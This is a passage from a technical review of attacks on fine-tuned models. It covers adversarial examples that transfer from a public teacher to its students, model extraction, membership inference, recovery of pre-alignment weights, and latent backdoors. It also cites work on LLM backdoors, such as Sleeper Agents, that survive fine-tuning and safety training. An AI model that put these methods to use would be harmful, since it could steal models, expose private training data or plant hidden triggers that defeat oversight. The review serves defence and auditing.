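For the three students with frozen layers, the whole attack worked, from identifying the teacher to making the student misclassify. Google's case is the most worrying, because the tutorial's sample code offered no setting to unfreeze the layers. The 99.4% figure does not apply to users who followed Microsoft's advice and fine-tuned every layer. The researchers say a model trained that way is similar to their own flower student, on which the targeted attack nearly always failed.

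For ethical reasons, the researchers did not attack real customers' models, and they told all three companies about the results before publication. They sent the images to the classifiers as files, which is easier than fooling a classifier with an altered picture seen through a camera.

Surprisingly, the attack worked 87.4% of the time on the fully fine-tuned PyTorch student, compared with 1.1% on the flower student, even though training could change every weight in both.

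Wang and colleagues think the likely reason is that the PyTorch student received very little training. It went through its data 25 times with a learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, of 0.001. The flower student went through its data 150 times with a rate of 0.01. The PyTorch student probably stayed close to its teacher's features while the flower student moved away from them, but the researchers did not measure the features.

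The gap looks larger than it is because the students have different numbers of labels. When the only labels are "ant" and "bee", any misclassified ant is labeled "bee", so a targeted attack is no harder than an untargeted one. It is therefore fairer to compare 87.4% with the flower student's untargeted result, 37.25%. The difference is still about 50 percentage points, even though the PyTorch images had the smaller budget.

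The two PyTorch students allow a fairer comparison because they share a task, and full fine-tuning lowered the success rate there by only 0.6 points. A "fine-tuned" student may therefore have kept nearly all of its teacher's features or lost most of them. The third premise depends on how far the weights moved, much as the learning rate affected whether fingerprinting pairs still matched.

However, the researchers report no result for identifying this student's teacher, and their fingerprint images are meant for students with frozen layers. The example shows only what an attacker could do after learning the teacher's identity in some other way, perhaps from the developer's documentation or with fingerprinting pairs.

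### Why the teacher's own mistakes did not carry over

A simpler plan would be to find images that the teacher misclassifies and send them to the student. Wang and colleagues tried this with one of the strongest attacks available at the time. Less than 0.3% of the images misled any of the four students.

A standard attack targets the teacher's last layer. It searches for the smallest change that pushes an image across the decision boundary, the line where the teacher switches from one label to another. The student's developer has replaced that layer with a new one that has different labels, so the student's boundaries lie elsewhere.

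Suppose a teacher uses two features to label an image "cat" when the first is larger than the second and "dog" otherwise. It labels an image with the features (5, 4) "cat", but a small change to (4.4, 4.6) switches the label to "dog". A student uses the same two features to label an image "indoors" when their sum is above 6 and "outdoors" otherwise. The sum is 9 before and after the change, so the student still labels the image "indoors".

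The imitation attack would copy the features of an outdoor photograph, say (1, 2). The student adds them to get 3 and outputs "outdoors". The attacker doesn't need to know this rule, because any rule gives the same output for the same features.

The 0.3% figure does not hold in every case, however. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) found that attacks built on a teacher's decision boundary transferred strongly to a student with the same labels. They trained a network on one collection of handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 74 images from another. They then altered new digits to mislead the teacher, changing no pixel by more than a sixteenth of its full range, and sent them to the student.

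After the change, the student recognised only 17.53% of the digits it had previously read correctly, while a network trained from scratch on the same task still recognised more than 80% of them. The teacher and student both classified the digits 0 to 9, so the fine-tuned student could inherit the teacher's last layer, and much of its decision boundary, along with the features.

Zhang and colleagues also tested sibling models. They fine-tuned two networks separately from the same parent, then attacked one with images made to fool the other. The attacked network still recognised 70.59% of the digits, so the attack was weaker than the one from parent to child but stronger than the one between unrelated networks. But in a task where the parent had learned from quite different images, siblings were no more vulnerable to each other's attack images than unrelated networks were.

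Fine-tuning also had one benefit. When the attacker had the victim's own weights and altered each image in a single step, fine-tuned students held up better than networks trained from scratch, with 84.96% against 50.86% in one comparison. For one student, images made on the teacher did more damage than images made on the student itself. This is probably because a one-step attack is weak, since a stronger attack with full access to the student should do at least as well as one that uses only the teacher.

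### When the attacker has no picture of the target

The imitation attack requires an example of the class to imitate, but someone who wants to get past a face recognition system may not know who is enrolled in it.

*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) showed that knowing the teacher can be enough to make the student misclassify. The attacker crafts images that make one of the teacher's features extremely large and keep the rest near zero. The student's last layer gives each feature more weight for some labels than for others, so the large feature tends to push one label's score far above the rest. The attacker can't tell beforehand which label that will be.

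They tested this on students of VGG-Face with frozen features. When the student recognised five people, 87.82% of the attack images led it to name one of them with more than 99% confidence. With 20 people, 79.16% did. Photographs of strangers had the same effect on the five-person student 12.6% of the time, so the system was not very secure even without the attack.

The method is much better at getting an attacker accepted as somebody than as a particular person, because targeting one person takes repeated attempts. With five people in the system, an attacker needed about 48 images on average before each person had been matched at least once. With 20 people, the average was 413.

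Knowing the teacher greatly reduces the number of queries an attack needs. Rezaei and Liu tuned a known black-box method, which ignores the teacher, on the five-person student and reached 76.12% success, but it used more than a million queries. Their own images needed one query each, because all the calculation took place on the teacher. That makes their attack far harder for a provider to block.

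A provider could stop this attack by checking for abnormal feature values. In the researchers' tests, ordinary faces never produced a value above about 47, while the attack images were designed to reach 1,000. When the researchers limited the value to 50, the attack almost never worked. The attack images also may not look like normal photographs, which limits their use where a person is watching.

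*Headless Horseman* (2020) also reported attacks that required no knowledge of the student's dataset or labels, and advised developers to take precautions when building sensitive applications on public networks.

### Newer image models

Most of the networks in those experiments are now old. Developers today often start from a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into general-purpose features for many tasks. CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 are widely used examples. Newer studies generally don't imitate a target image. They push an image's features as far as possible from where they started:

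x′ = argmin over z of cos(T(z), T(x)), with no pixel changing by more than ε

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The attacker doesn't need a target image or knowledge of the student's labels, but can't choose which wrong answer the student gives.

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test, covering 352 classifiers trained from 21 public teachers with four fine-tuning methods and four datasets. Images made using only the teacher misled the students more often than a strong attack that queried the student many times, and nearly as often as an attack with full access to the student's weights.

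They also simulated attackers who knew the student's training data or how its developer had fine-tuned it, and who could build a similar student to practise on. This extra knowledge helped little. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that having the teacher's weights is about as useful as knowing everything else about how the developer made the student. If so, identifying the teacher gives an attacker most of what they need.

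*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the same experiments, reports that the attack worked regardless of the dataset, fine-tuning method or number of new layers. The flower student mostly resisted, but the newer work counts any wrong label as a success, so its results shouldn't be compared with the 1.1%. The fine-tuned students may also have stayed closer to their teachers than the flower student did, which could explain some of the difference. The 21 teachers are fairly old, with designs such as AlexNet and ResNet-50 and training methods no more recent than 2021.

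Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested newer encoders, including DINOv2. They changed each pixel value by at most about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A single altered image could mislead both a classifier and a system that outlines the objects in a picture, because both used the same features. An attack designed for one task worked poorly on the other, for much the same reason that attacks on the teacher's own boundary failed in 2018. The encoder stayed frozen in the classification and outlining tests, so the third premise was true by design.

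In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked CLIP and other transformer-based encoders. Their attacks also disrupted image captioning, image search and the estimation of distances in a scene.

When developers fine-tune the encoder as well, the attack can need more careful design. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) studies how attacks transfer between CLIP and two models derived from it, one that finds objects and one that outlines them. The image changes that best mislead a model on one task can conflict with those that mislead a model on another, so the study builds the altered image in two stages and weights the parts. The same images then misled both the original CLIP and its more specialised derivatives.

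Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, treat attacks that survive fine-tuning as an established threat. They cite an earlier experiment in which, before the developer took any countermeasure, the model classified 81.99% of ordinary images correctly but only 35.58% of images altered with the help of the public encoder, so the attack still failed on about a third of the images.

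The attacker also needs the right teacher. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that images altered using the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, two models that can describe pictures, rarely misled models with other encoders. Qwen-VL and LLaVA, one of those other models, both use a version of CLIP, but Qwen-VL's is larger. Knowing that a product uses "some kind of CLIP" may therefore not be enough, and a fingerprint that identifies the exact encoder would be valuable to the attacker.

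Even with the right teacher, a high average success rate doesn't guarantee that a given image will work. Arakelyan and colleagues cite research by Katzir and Elovici, who found it almost impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial example would transfer to an unseen model. This matters much less to an attacker who can send a hundred images than to one who gets a single attempt before an alarm goes off.

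The large recent tests by Arakelyan and colleagues and Pulfer and colleagues measure untargeted attacks. They are good evidence that an outsider can make a student give wrong answers by attacking its teacher. The best figures for targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong answer, are still those from 2018, and they were high only for students that had kept their teacher's features almost unchanged.

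### Language models

The argument about inherited features also applies to text, even though an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that attacks prepared on a chat model's own base transfer to it better than attacks prepared on unrelated models. They also cite an earlier study in which adversarial inputs made on a base model misled the text classifiers fine-tuned from it.

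## Copying the student and inferring its training data

A thief who knows nothing about the model they are copying has to learn everything from its answers to queries, including how to recognise an edge. If they know the teacher, they can start from its downloaded weights and learn only what the student added. An attacker can also use the teacher to find out which records the developer used to train the student.

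If a student has frozen layers, one new last layer and ten labels, and its teacher produces 512 features, the new layer holds 512 × 10 weights and ten biases, or 5,130 numbers. The teacher may hold many millions. If the service returns exact probabilities, the thief can calculate the new layer instead of training it. In S(x) = W·T(x) + B, the thief knows T(x) for every image they send. They also know the difference between any two labels' scores, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Each query therefore gives one linear equation for each pair of labels, with 513 unknowns (512 weight differences and one bias difference). In principle, 513 sufficiently varied images are enough to build a layer that gives the same probabilities as the student's.

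This shortcut fails if the service returns only the top label or if the developer fine-tuned the copied layers. In either case, the thief has to train an approximate copy.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy's accuracy is the share of test inputs it answers correctly. Its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. The table shows invented results for three copies of a classifier, tested on ten images.

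| Model | Images it gets wrong | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 and 10 | 80% | |
| Copy A | 9 and 10, with the original's wrong labels | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | 1 and 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Copy C | none | 100% | 80% |

Copy B agrees with the original only on images 3 to 8, though both are right eight times out of ten. A thief who wants to sell a rival service would prefer copy C. A thief who wants to practise attacks before trying them on the original would prefer copy A, because it has the same weaknesses as the original. Chen and colleagues link the two measures to the same two motives.

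Knowing the teacher should especially help a copy's fidelity to the student. If the teacher's feature layers produce similar features for two images, the student will tend to confuse them, and so will a copy built on the same layers.

### How much the right teacher helps

Chen and colleagues tested this on four students that sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes and whose teachers were AlexNet, ResNet18, VGG16 and VGG19. They tried to copy each student from each of the four teachers. They queried the students with pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection that does not overlap with the students' training data, and the students returned only the top label. They then compared the copies on 10,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

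With about 10,000 queries or more, the copy that started from the right teacher had both the highest accuracy and the highest fidelity. The researchers describe its lead in fidelity as obvious but its accuracy only as relatively high. They plot the results but don't state the size of the gain, so the test is better evidence for the ranking than for how much a thief would benefit. The copies' new layers also had the same design as the student's, which a real thief would have to guess.

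A thief who has only the AlexNet student's answers can reproduce them more closely with a copy built on AlexNet than with one built on ResNet18, because those answers depend on AlexNet's features. ResNet18 is the better starting point for anyone who has correct labels. With frozen features, students of ResNet18 averaged 88.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while students of AlexNet averaged 62.35%.

Identifying the teacher first takes only a few hundred queries, which adds little to the 10,000 or more needed for the copy.

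Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, examined how much a thief gains from starting with a pretrained language model rather than an untrained one, which a comparison between four pretrained networks can't show. Their main victim was a version of BERT-large, an early Google language model, fine-tuned to answer questions by picking out a passage from a paragraph. They sent it 87,599 queries, each a Wikipedia paragraph with a nonsensical question made from words in that paragraph, at an estimated cost of $115. The table gives each copy's score on real questions, where 100 means that its answers match the correct ones word for word. The victim scored 90.6.

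| Starting point of the copy | Score |
|---|---|
| BERT-large, the victim's own teacher | 86.1 |
| XLNet-large, a stronger language model | 89.2 |
| QANet, a small network without a pretrained language model | 58.9 |

QANet reached 79.6 when trained on the original questions and answers, so its small size explains only part of its poor result. Starting from a pretrained model clearly helped the attacker, but that model didn't have to be the victim's own teacher. XLNet-large did about three points better than the teacher.

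The researchers found the same pattern with two sizes of BERT, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the victim came from the smaller BERT, a copy started from the larger one was slightly more accurate (76.3%) than a copy started from the smaller one (75.7%). They conclude that a thief should start from the strongest model available and that matching the victim's starting model is "a secondary concern".

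That conclusion applies to accuracy, because these comparisons did not measure fidelity. Krishna and colleagues measured fidelity for copies that started from the victim's own teacher. The copy's answers overlapped with the victim's by 86.6 points out of 100 on real questions, but by only 59.2 on new Wikipedia queries like those it had trained on. Even a copy from the right teacher can differ a lot from the original on strange inputs, which are often the ones an attacker wants to practise on.

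Returning only labels did not protect the victim much. On the sentence task, it lowered the copy's accuracy from 77.8% to 77.1%.

More recent results on image models make the right teacher look more important. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, copied students whose developers had used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way of making adapters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

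W′ = W + AB

A is a tall, narrow matrix, and B is a short, wide one. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a rank of 4, A is 1,000 by 4 and B is 4 by 1,000, so together they hold 8,000 numbers. A thief with the right base model has to learn only a correction of this size.

The thief in these experiments knew the names of the student's classes. A language model turned each name into varied descriptions, an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures, and the student labelled up to 10,000 of them. The thief then trained a new LoRA correction on the student's own base or a different one. The accuracies are for the more elaborate of the study's two methods.

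| Task | Student | Copy, same base | Copy, different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.09% | 73.23% | 50.14% |
| Objects | 94.47% | 89.30% | 65.01% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.52% | 82.61% | 65.07% |
| Food | 91.07% | 80.57% | 44.53% |
| Flowers | 98.66% | 87.46% | 61.16% |

Using the right base raised the copy's accuracy by between 17 and 36 percentage points. The gap was even larger for Knockoff Nets, an older method that uses existing pictures as queries. The accuracy of its copy of the bird classifier fell from 70.95% to 6.77% with a different base.

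In the study's detailed results, the highest success rate, 96.60%, is for the indoor scenes with the same base. The best result with a different base is 76.09%, although the abstract gives a rate of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios". The rate is the copy's accuracy divided by the student's (82.61 / 85.52). It doesn't measure fidelity, because a copy could score 100% and still disagree with the student on many images.

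These results may be consistent with the BERT ones. XLNet-large was a stronger model than the victim's teacher, and the BERT thief could change every weight of the copy. A thief who trains only a small correction is less able to compensate for the wrong base, and a different base may also suit the task less well. The exact teacher is therefore most useful to a thief who wants fidelity or has no stronger model to start from.

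*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early techniques needed millions of queries, while later ones select a few informative prompts. This gives providers less time to notice an attack. Copying a commercial chatbot this way is a form of distillation.

A stolen copy can also help expose private data. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021), attackers copied a BERT-based service and then used the copy to infer private attributes, which increased the leakage.

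### Which records the student learned from

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

The attack works because models usually fit their training examples better than new ones. A classifier might give the right label a probability of 99% for a photograph in its training data and 80% for a similar new photograph. To learn to recognize this difference, an attacker can train a shadow model, which imitates the target but has training data the attacker knows. They then train a second classifier to predict from the shadow model's scores whether a record was in that model's training data, and apply this classifier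 to the target's scores.

In *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried this on transfer learning. They trained a teacher on pictures of objects and fine-tuned it into three students, which recognised everyday things, flowers and faces. They report the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen training record than to a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

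| Model the attacker queries | Whose training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher's | 0.906 |
| Students | Teacher's | 0.495 to 0.528 |
| Students | Students' | 0.954 to 0.998 |

The students leaked a lot about their training data. The figures are probably near the high end of what an attacker can expect, because the students were trained for 50 passes over fairly small datasets, which encourages memorisation. The attacker also saw the students' scores and had similar data for the shadow models.

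The middle row shows that this attack failed on these three students. That is not enough to support Zou and colleagues' broader conclusion that a student does not leak membership of its teacher's data. An attacker who has identified the teacher can query it directly, so they don't need the student for this purpose.

The attack on the students' data became much weaker as the developer froze more layers, probably because fewer weights could memorise the new images. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because freezing more layers also makes the teacher easier to identify and the student easier to fool.

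### The base model as a reference

Shadow models take effort to train and need suitable data. An attacker who has the base model of a fine-tuned language model can compare the two instead, because the base model was not trained on the fine-tuning data.

The comparison uses the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. At each position, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss L is the average of −log p over all these probabilities p, so a lower loss means a better fit. The score of a record x is

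score(x) = L(x; base) − L(x; student)

A high score means that fine-tuning greatly improved the model's fit to this record. The attacker guesses "member" if the score is above a chosen threshold. Here are three records with invented losses.

| Record | Loss, base | Loss, student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common news phrase, not in the training data | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A medical note from the training data | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
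| A similar medical note, not in the training data | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The news phrase has a low loss under the student because it is easy to predict, and the base model predicts it almost as well. An attacker who looked only at the student's loss would judge this phrase the most likely member of the training data. The first medical note has a much higher score because the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 3% under the base model to 12% under the student.

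The third record shows the weakness of the method. Fine-tuning on medical notes also improves the student's fit to medical notes it has never seen. The attacker has to distinguish a score of 1.4 from 1.0, and with real records the two groups' scores overlap.

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much using the base model as a reference helps the attacks. They used LoRA to fine-tune three language models, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B, on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions. They trained on 8,000 to 10,000 records for three rounds, stopping before the models overfitted badly, and tested the attacks on 512 training records and 512 other records from the same source. The table shows the attacks' AUC against Llama-2, without and with the base model as a reference.

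| Attack | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.648 → 0.705 | 0.530 → 0.583 | 0.600 → 0.609 |
| Loss compared with reworded versions of the record | 0.613 → 0.718 | 0.500 → 0.646 | 0.551 → 0.646 |
| Min-K%++, which uses the least expected tokens | 0.735 → 0.765 | 0.687 → 0.721 | 0.689 → 0.775 |

Across six attacks and three datasets, the reference improved 17 of the 18 results for Llama-2. It is also the most convenient reference, since the attacker can download it. Two alternatives, which the researchers had to fine-tune themselves, generally helped less and made the Min-K%++ attack worse. The researchers did not test an attacker who has identified the wrong base.

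An AUC of 0.775 is too low to prove anything about a single person. At that AUC, a threshold could catch 70% of members and wrongly flag 30% of other records. If an attacker tested 1,000 records, ten of them from the training data, they would flag about seven members and 297 others. The attack is more useful for choosing which records to examine further, or for measuring how much a model leaks overall.

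The risk grows with the length of training. After ten rounds, the best attacks came close to an AUC of 1, especially against Llama-2. By then the student's own loss revealed so much that using the base model no longer always helped, and on the conversation data, attacks that didn't use it did better.

Dropout, a precaution that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154 with little effect on the model's usefulness. Choosing which layers to fine-tune also helped. When the researchers restricted LoRA to one type of layer in Llama-2, the best AUC on news fell from 0.765 to 0.585, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting new articles.

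Ran and colleagues assume that the attacker has the student's weights and knows its base. That assumption is realistic for a LoRA adapter on Hugging Face, which needs its base to run and usually names it. Fingerprinting matters more when a developer has merged the adapter into the base's weights without naming the base. A service that returns only generated text protects its users better, because an outsider can't calculate the loss of a given record from that text.

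### Recovering a private teacher from its students

All of this requires the teacher's weights, which a developer might keep private while publishing several students. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that those weights can be recovered from the students.

Suppose a developer makes several LoRA students from one teacher and merges each correction into the weights. For any one layer, student i then has the matrix

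W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

W is the teacher's matrix, which all the students share, and Mᵢ is the student's own correction, whose rank is at most r. A single student is not enough to find W, because its own matrix with a correction of zero would fit the equation perfectly. Several students narrow down the possibilities, since one W has to explain all of them with only a low-rank correction for each. The researchers look for the W and Mᵢ that minimise

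Σᵢ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², with the rank of every Mᵢ at most r

Their method first guesses W by averaging the students' matrices. This guess still contains the average of all the corrections, so the method refines it. It subtracts the guess from each student's matrix and keeps only the r strongest components of the difference as an estimate of that student's correction. It then subtracts the estimated corrections from the students' matrices, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats.

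The attacker doesn't need to know the corrections' ranks in advance. Subtracting one student from another cancels W and leaves Mᵢ − Mⱼ, whose rank is at most the sum of the two corrections' ranks. The researchers compared many pairs this way and estimated every rank correctly in their tests.

Given five students of an image classifier, the method recovered a network that behaved almost exactly like the teacher. It also worked on the image generator Stable Diffusion and on the language model Mistral-7B, where it took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. It needs no training data and never runs the models.

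The Mistral result matters for safety because the students had been trained to align with human preferences. A developer may publish only the aligned versions and assume that nobody can recover the original. Recovering its weights undoes the alignment training and gives an attacker or investigator a candidate teacher that they could not have downloaded.

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer that had published several LoRA-aligned versions of a foundation model, so the danger was still mostly hypothetical. The attacker also needs the weights of several students and has to be right that they share a teacher. The method would not recover the teacher of fully fine-tuned students, because full fine-tuning removes the low-rank limit the calculation depends on.

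## Finding the students of a compromised teacher

An attacker can tamper with a teacher before anyone builds on it, and its students may inherit the flaw. The attacker wants to find these students to exploit them, while an investigator wants to find them to warn their owners.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, sets off. For example, a face recognition model might name people correctly but identify anyone wearing a certain sticker as the head of security. Ordinary tests miss this because their images don't contain the trigger.

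### A backdoor that waits for its target

A conventional backdoor links the trigger to one of the model's labels. It works badly in a teacher because the student's developer removes the last layer and its labels. A public teacher also rarely has a label for the person the attacker wants to impersonate.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, avoided both problems with what they call a latent backdoor. They altered a teacher's weights so that any image with the trigger, a small square in one corner, produces nearly the same features at a chosen layer as photographs of the target person. They then restored the teacher's original last layer. The teacher therefore has no label for the target, and scanning its labels does not reveal the backdoor.

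The student's developer unknowingly activates the backdoor by freezing the copied layers, adding the target as a new label and training the new layers to recognise the target's features. Images with the trigger have those features too, so the student gives them the target's label, for the same reason that it gives matching labels to a fingerprinting pair. If the student has no label for the target, the attacker can't impersonate that person, though the trigger may still cause some other mistake.

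Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks. The table shows how often the trigger worked when the attacker had several photographs of the target (at most 50) or only one. The last two columns compare the student's accuracy on ordinary images with that of a student of the clean teacher.

| Task | Success, several photographs | Success, one photograph | Accuracy, compromised teacher | Accuracy, clean teacher |
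|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The researchers describe the accuracies as comparable, which is true of three tasks, but the face student lost 5.6 points. A developer who also tried the clean teacher might notice the drop.

The attacker needs no access to the student's training data. In a more realistic test, the researchers cropped a volunteer's irises from photographs they found online, and the trigger worked 90.8% of the time on a student trained with phone pictures of eight people. An attacker can also prepare one teacher for several possible targets. With nine politicians as targets, the trigger still worked about 60% of the time.

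Inspecting the student may not reveal the trigger either. Neural Cleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct triggers from a model's behaviour, produced a pattern quite different from the real trigger. An investigator may therefore know that a teacher is compromised but have no trigger to test its students with.

### Whether it survives further training

Latent backdoors of this kind depend on frozen layers. Yao and colleagues put one in the 14th layer of a 16-layer face model and found that its success fell to 0% if the student's developer retrained any earlier layer. But the developer doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, so the safest option is to fine-tune every layer, which lowers accuracy when there is little data.

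Heavy retraining also weakens the fingerprint, so the students that are hardest to trace may often have lost the backdoor. This is only a tendency, and it is less reassuring for language models.

A student language model normally keeps its teacher's vocabulary, so an attacker can link a trigger directly to a harmful output without waiting for a new label. The backdoor then only has to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary backdoors weaken as users fine-tune the model. It also presents a backdoor that ordinary training is less likely to suppress, with a reported persistence of over 99% in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models through a series of fine-tuning tasks.

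*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites researchers who proposed fine-tuning on clean data as a remedy that takes few resources, and others who found that poisoning can survive it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which the paper cites, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors that make a model write insecure code stayed active through reinforcement learning intended to make the model safe. An investigator therefore can't rule out a backdoor in a student just because its developer fine-tuned it.

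### Telling the poisoned release from the clean one

Modifying a good teacher is easier than training a new one, so a compromised teacher is usually a slightly modified copy of a clean model. An investigator may have to work out which of the two a student came from.

Chen and colleagues tested this with latent backdoors. For each of three image collections, they took three clean teachers (the two versions of AlexNet and ResNet18) and made a backdoored version of each by fine-tuning it. This gave six candidates per collection, and they built three students from each candidate, for 54 students in all. Their main text names CIFAR-100 as the third collection, but the appendix names STL10, which fits the experiment better because the teachers learned classes 0 to 4 and the students classes 5 to 9.

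The method identified the correct teacher for 19 of the 27 students of backdoored teachers (70%) and for 15 of the 27 students of clean ones (56%). Both results are far better than chance, since guessing at random among the six candidates would be right for about 4.5 of 27 students.

Much of that success could come from recognising the right pair of twins, which the main experiments had already shown to be easy. Someone who always found the right pair and then tossed a coin would average 13.5 correct answers out of 27. They would get 19 or more right only 2.6% of the time, but 15 or more about 35% of the time. Across both groups, they would match or beat the total of 34 correct answers about 4% of the time. These figures slightly overstate the evidence for the method, because they treat all 54 students as independent although every three share a teacher.

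Chen and colleagues don't report which teachers the method named in its 20 wrong answers. If some had a different architecture from the correct teacher, the method is better at separating twins than these comparisons suggest, but worse at finding the right pair. The researchers conclude that fingerprinting can possibly identify vulnerable teachers. Their results support using it to narrow the search to a pair, but are weak evidence that it can pick the poisoned twin.

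Suppose an investigator has 1,000 services built from one pair of twins, 100 of them from the poisoned release. If all the wrong answers in the experiment named the twin, the method would flag about 70 of those 100 services, along with 400 of the 900 built from the clean release. Only about 15% of the flagged services would have the poisoned teacher, and the method would miss 30 services that have it. It would be safer to treat students of either release as suspect and look for other evidence.

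An investigator who has the trigger can get much better evidence by adding it to twenty varied pictures and sending them to the service. A student that still has the backdoor will probably give most of the pictures the same label, while a student of the clean release should label most of them by what they show. Mostly correct labels would suggest that the trigger doesn't work on this student, but they wouldn't prove that the student came from the clean release, since retraining may have removed the backdoor.

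The owner can often settle the question without any queries. If they kept the teacher file they downloaded, they can compare its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, with those of the two releases. Changing even one weight changes the checksum.

Even with the student's weights, an investigator can't always tell which of two closely related models it came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares samples of a language model's weights with those of known base models. The tool reports a tie when two related bases fit almost equally well, as can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B. For a recall, naming both candidates is more useful than forcing a choice between them.

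### What the registry can tell

Suppose somebody reports a flaw in a model on Hugging Face, and the site wants to reach everyone who built on that model. The site first has to establish what kind of flaw it is. Some model files contain malicious code that runs when a program loads them, and saving the student in a safer file format can remove that code. But *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that a safe format doesn't remove malicious behaviour in the model itself. A backdoor in the weights can therefore still pass to the student.

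The site can then list the flawed model's children, meaning the models that declare it as their base, and then the children of those models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced declared children for 16,977 models that a security database had flagged for unsafe files, backdoors or other flaws. Only 136 of the flagged models had declared children. They had 419 in total, of which the database had flagged 43.

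The other 376 children are not necessarily safe. One flagged model, a text-sentiment classifier, had 24 children. Only four had moved to the safer file format, and most had not been scanned.

The true number of children is probably also higher than 419, because the researchers relied on Hugging Face's base-model field, which is optional and unverified. *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2.75 million repositories on the site in March 2026 and found that 74.2% had no lineage information. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Some of these models have no parent to declare, so the share that left out a parent must be lower.

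Records can also be false, because users copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that misstate the model's origin. A recall based on such records will warn some people needlessly and miss others whose models are affected.

The site can recover some links by searching more widely. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that some models name their parent only in a configuration file and others only in the README, the text page that describes the model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested 2,055 cases in which the base was known but the structured field had been removed. In just over half, it found the right base among the models named in the remaining README text. The share is probably lower for models whose developers never filled in the field.

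The site must also decide what counts as a student. Longpre and colleagues call a model derived if its developer took another model's weights and then trained, quantized or merged them. They exclude models that share only an architecture or code. This definition suits a flaw in the weights, but it leaves out students trained only on the teacher's outputs.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, their origins and their known vulnerabilities, as *TAIBOM* (2025) explains. If a component turns out to be unsafe, a company can search its lists to find the programs that use it. An AI bill of materials would do the same for models, and could include the base model and training data.

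The standards are still developing. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes extending SPDX, an international standard for software, to cover AI. Other frameworks from researchers have no formal standard yet, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026).

A bill that a program generates afterwards depends on the quality of the public records it draws on. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but only 19.5% for the part that comes from the model's documentation. Only 39% of the bills named a dataset, which would make it hard to recall models trained on poisoned data. The score measures documentation in general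 rather than lineage, but lineage records are open to the same problem. If a developer leaves out the base model or names the wrong one, a program that copies the record will repeat the error.

Creating the bill during training would be more reliable. Erfan and colleagues cite AIBoMGen, a system that records the datasets and training environment as the model is trained and signs the result so others can detect later changes. This would help with future students whose developers take part, but not with the millions of models already published.

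### Looking for undeclared students

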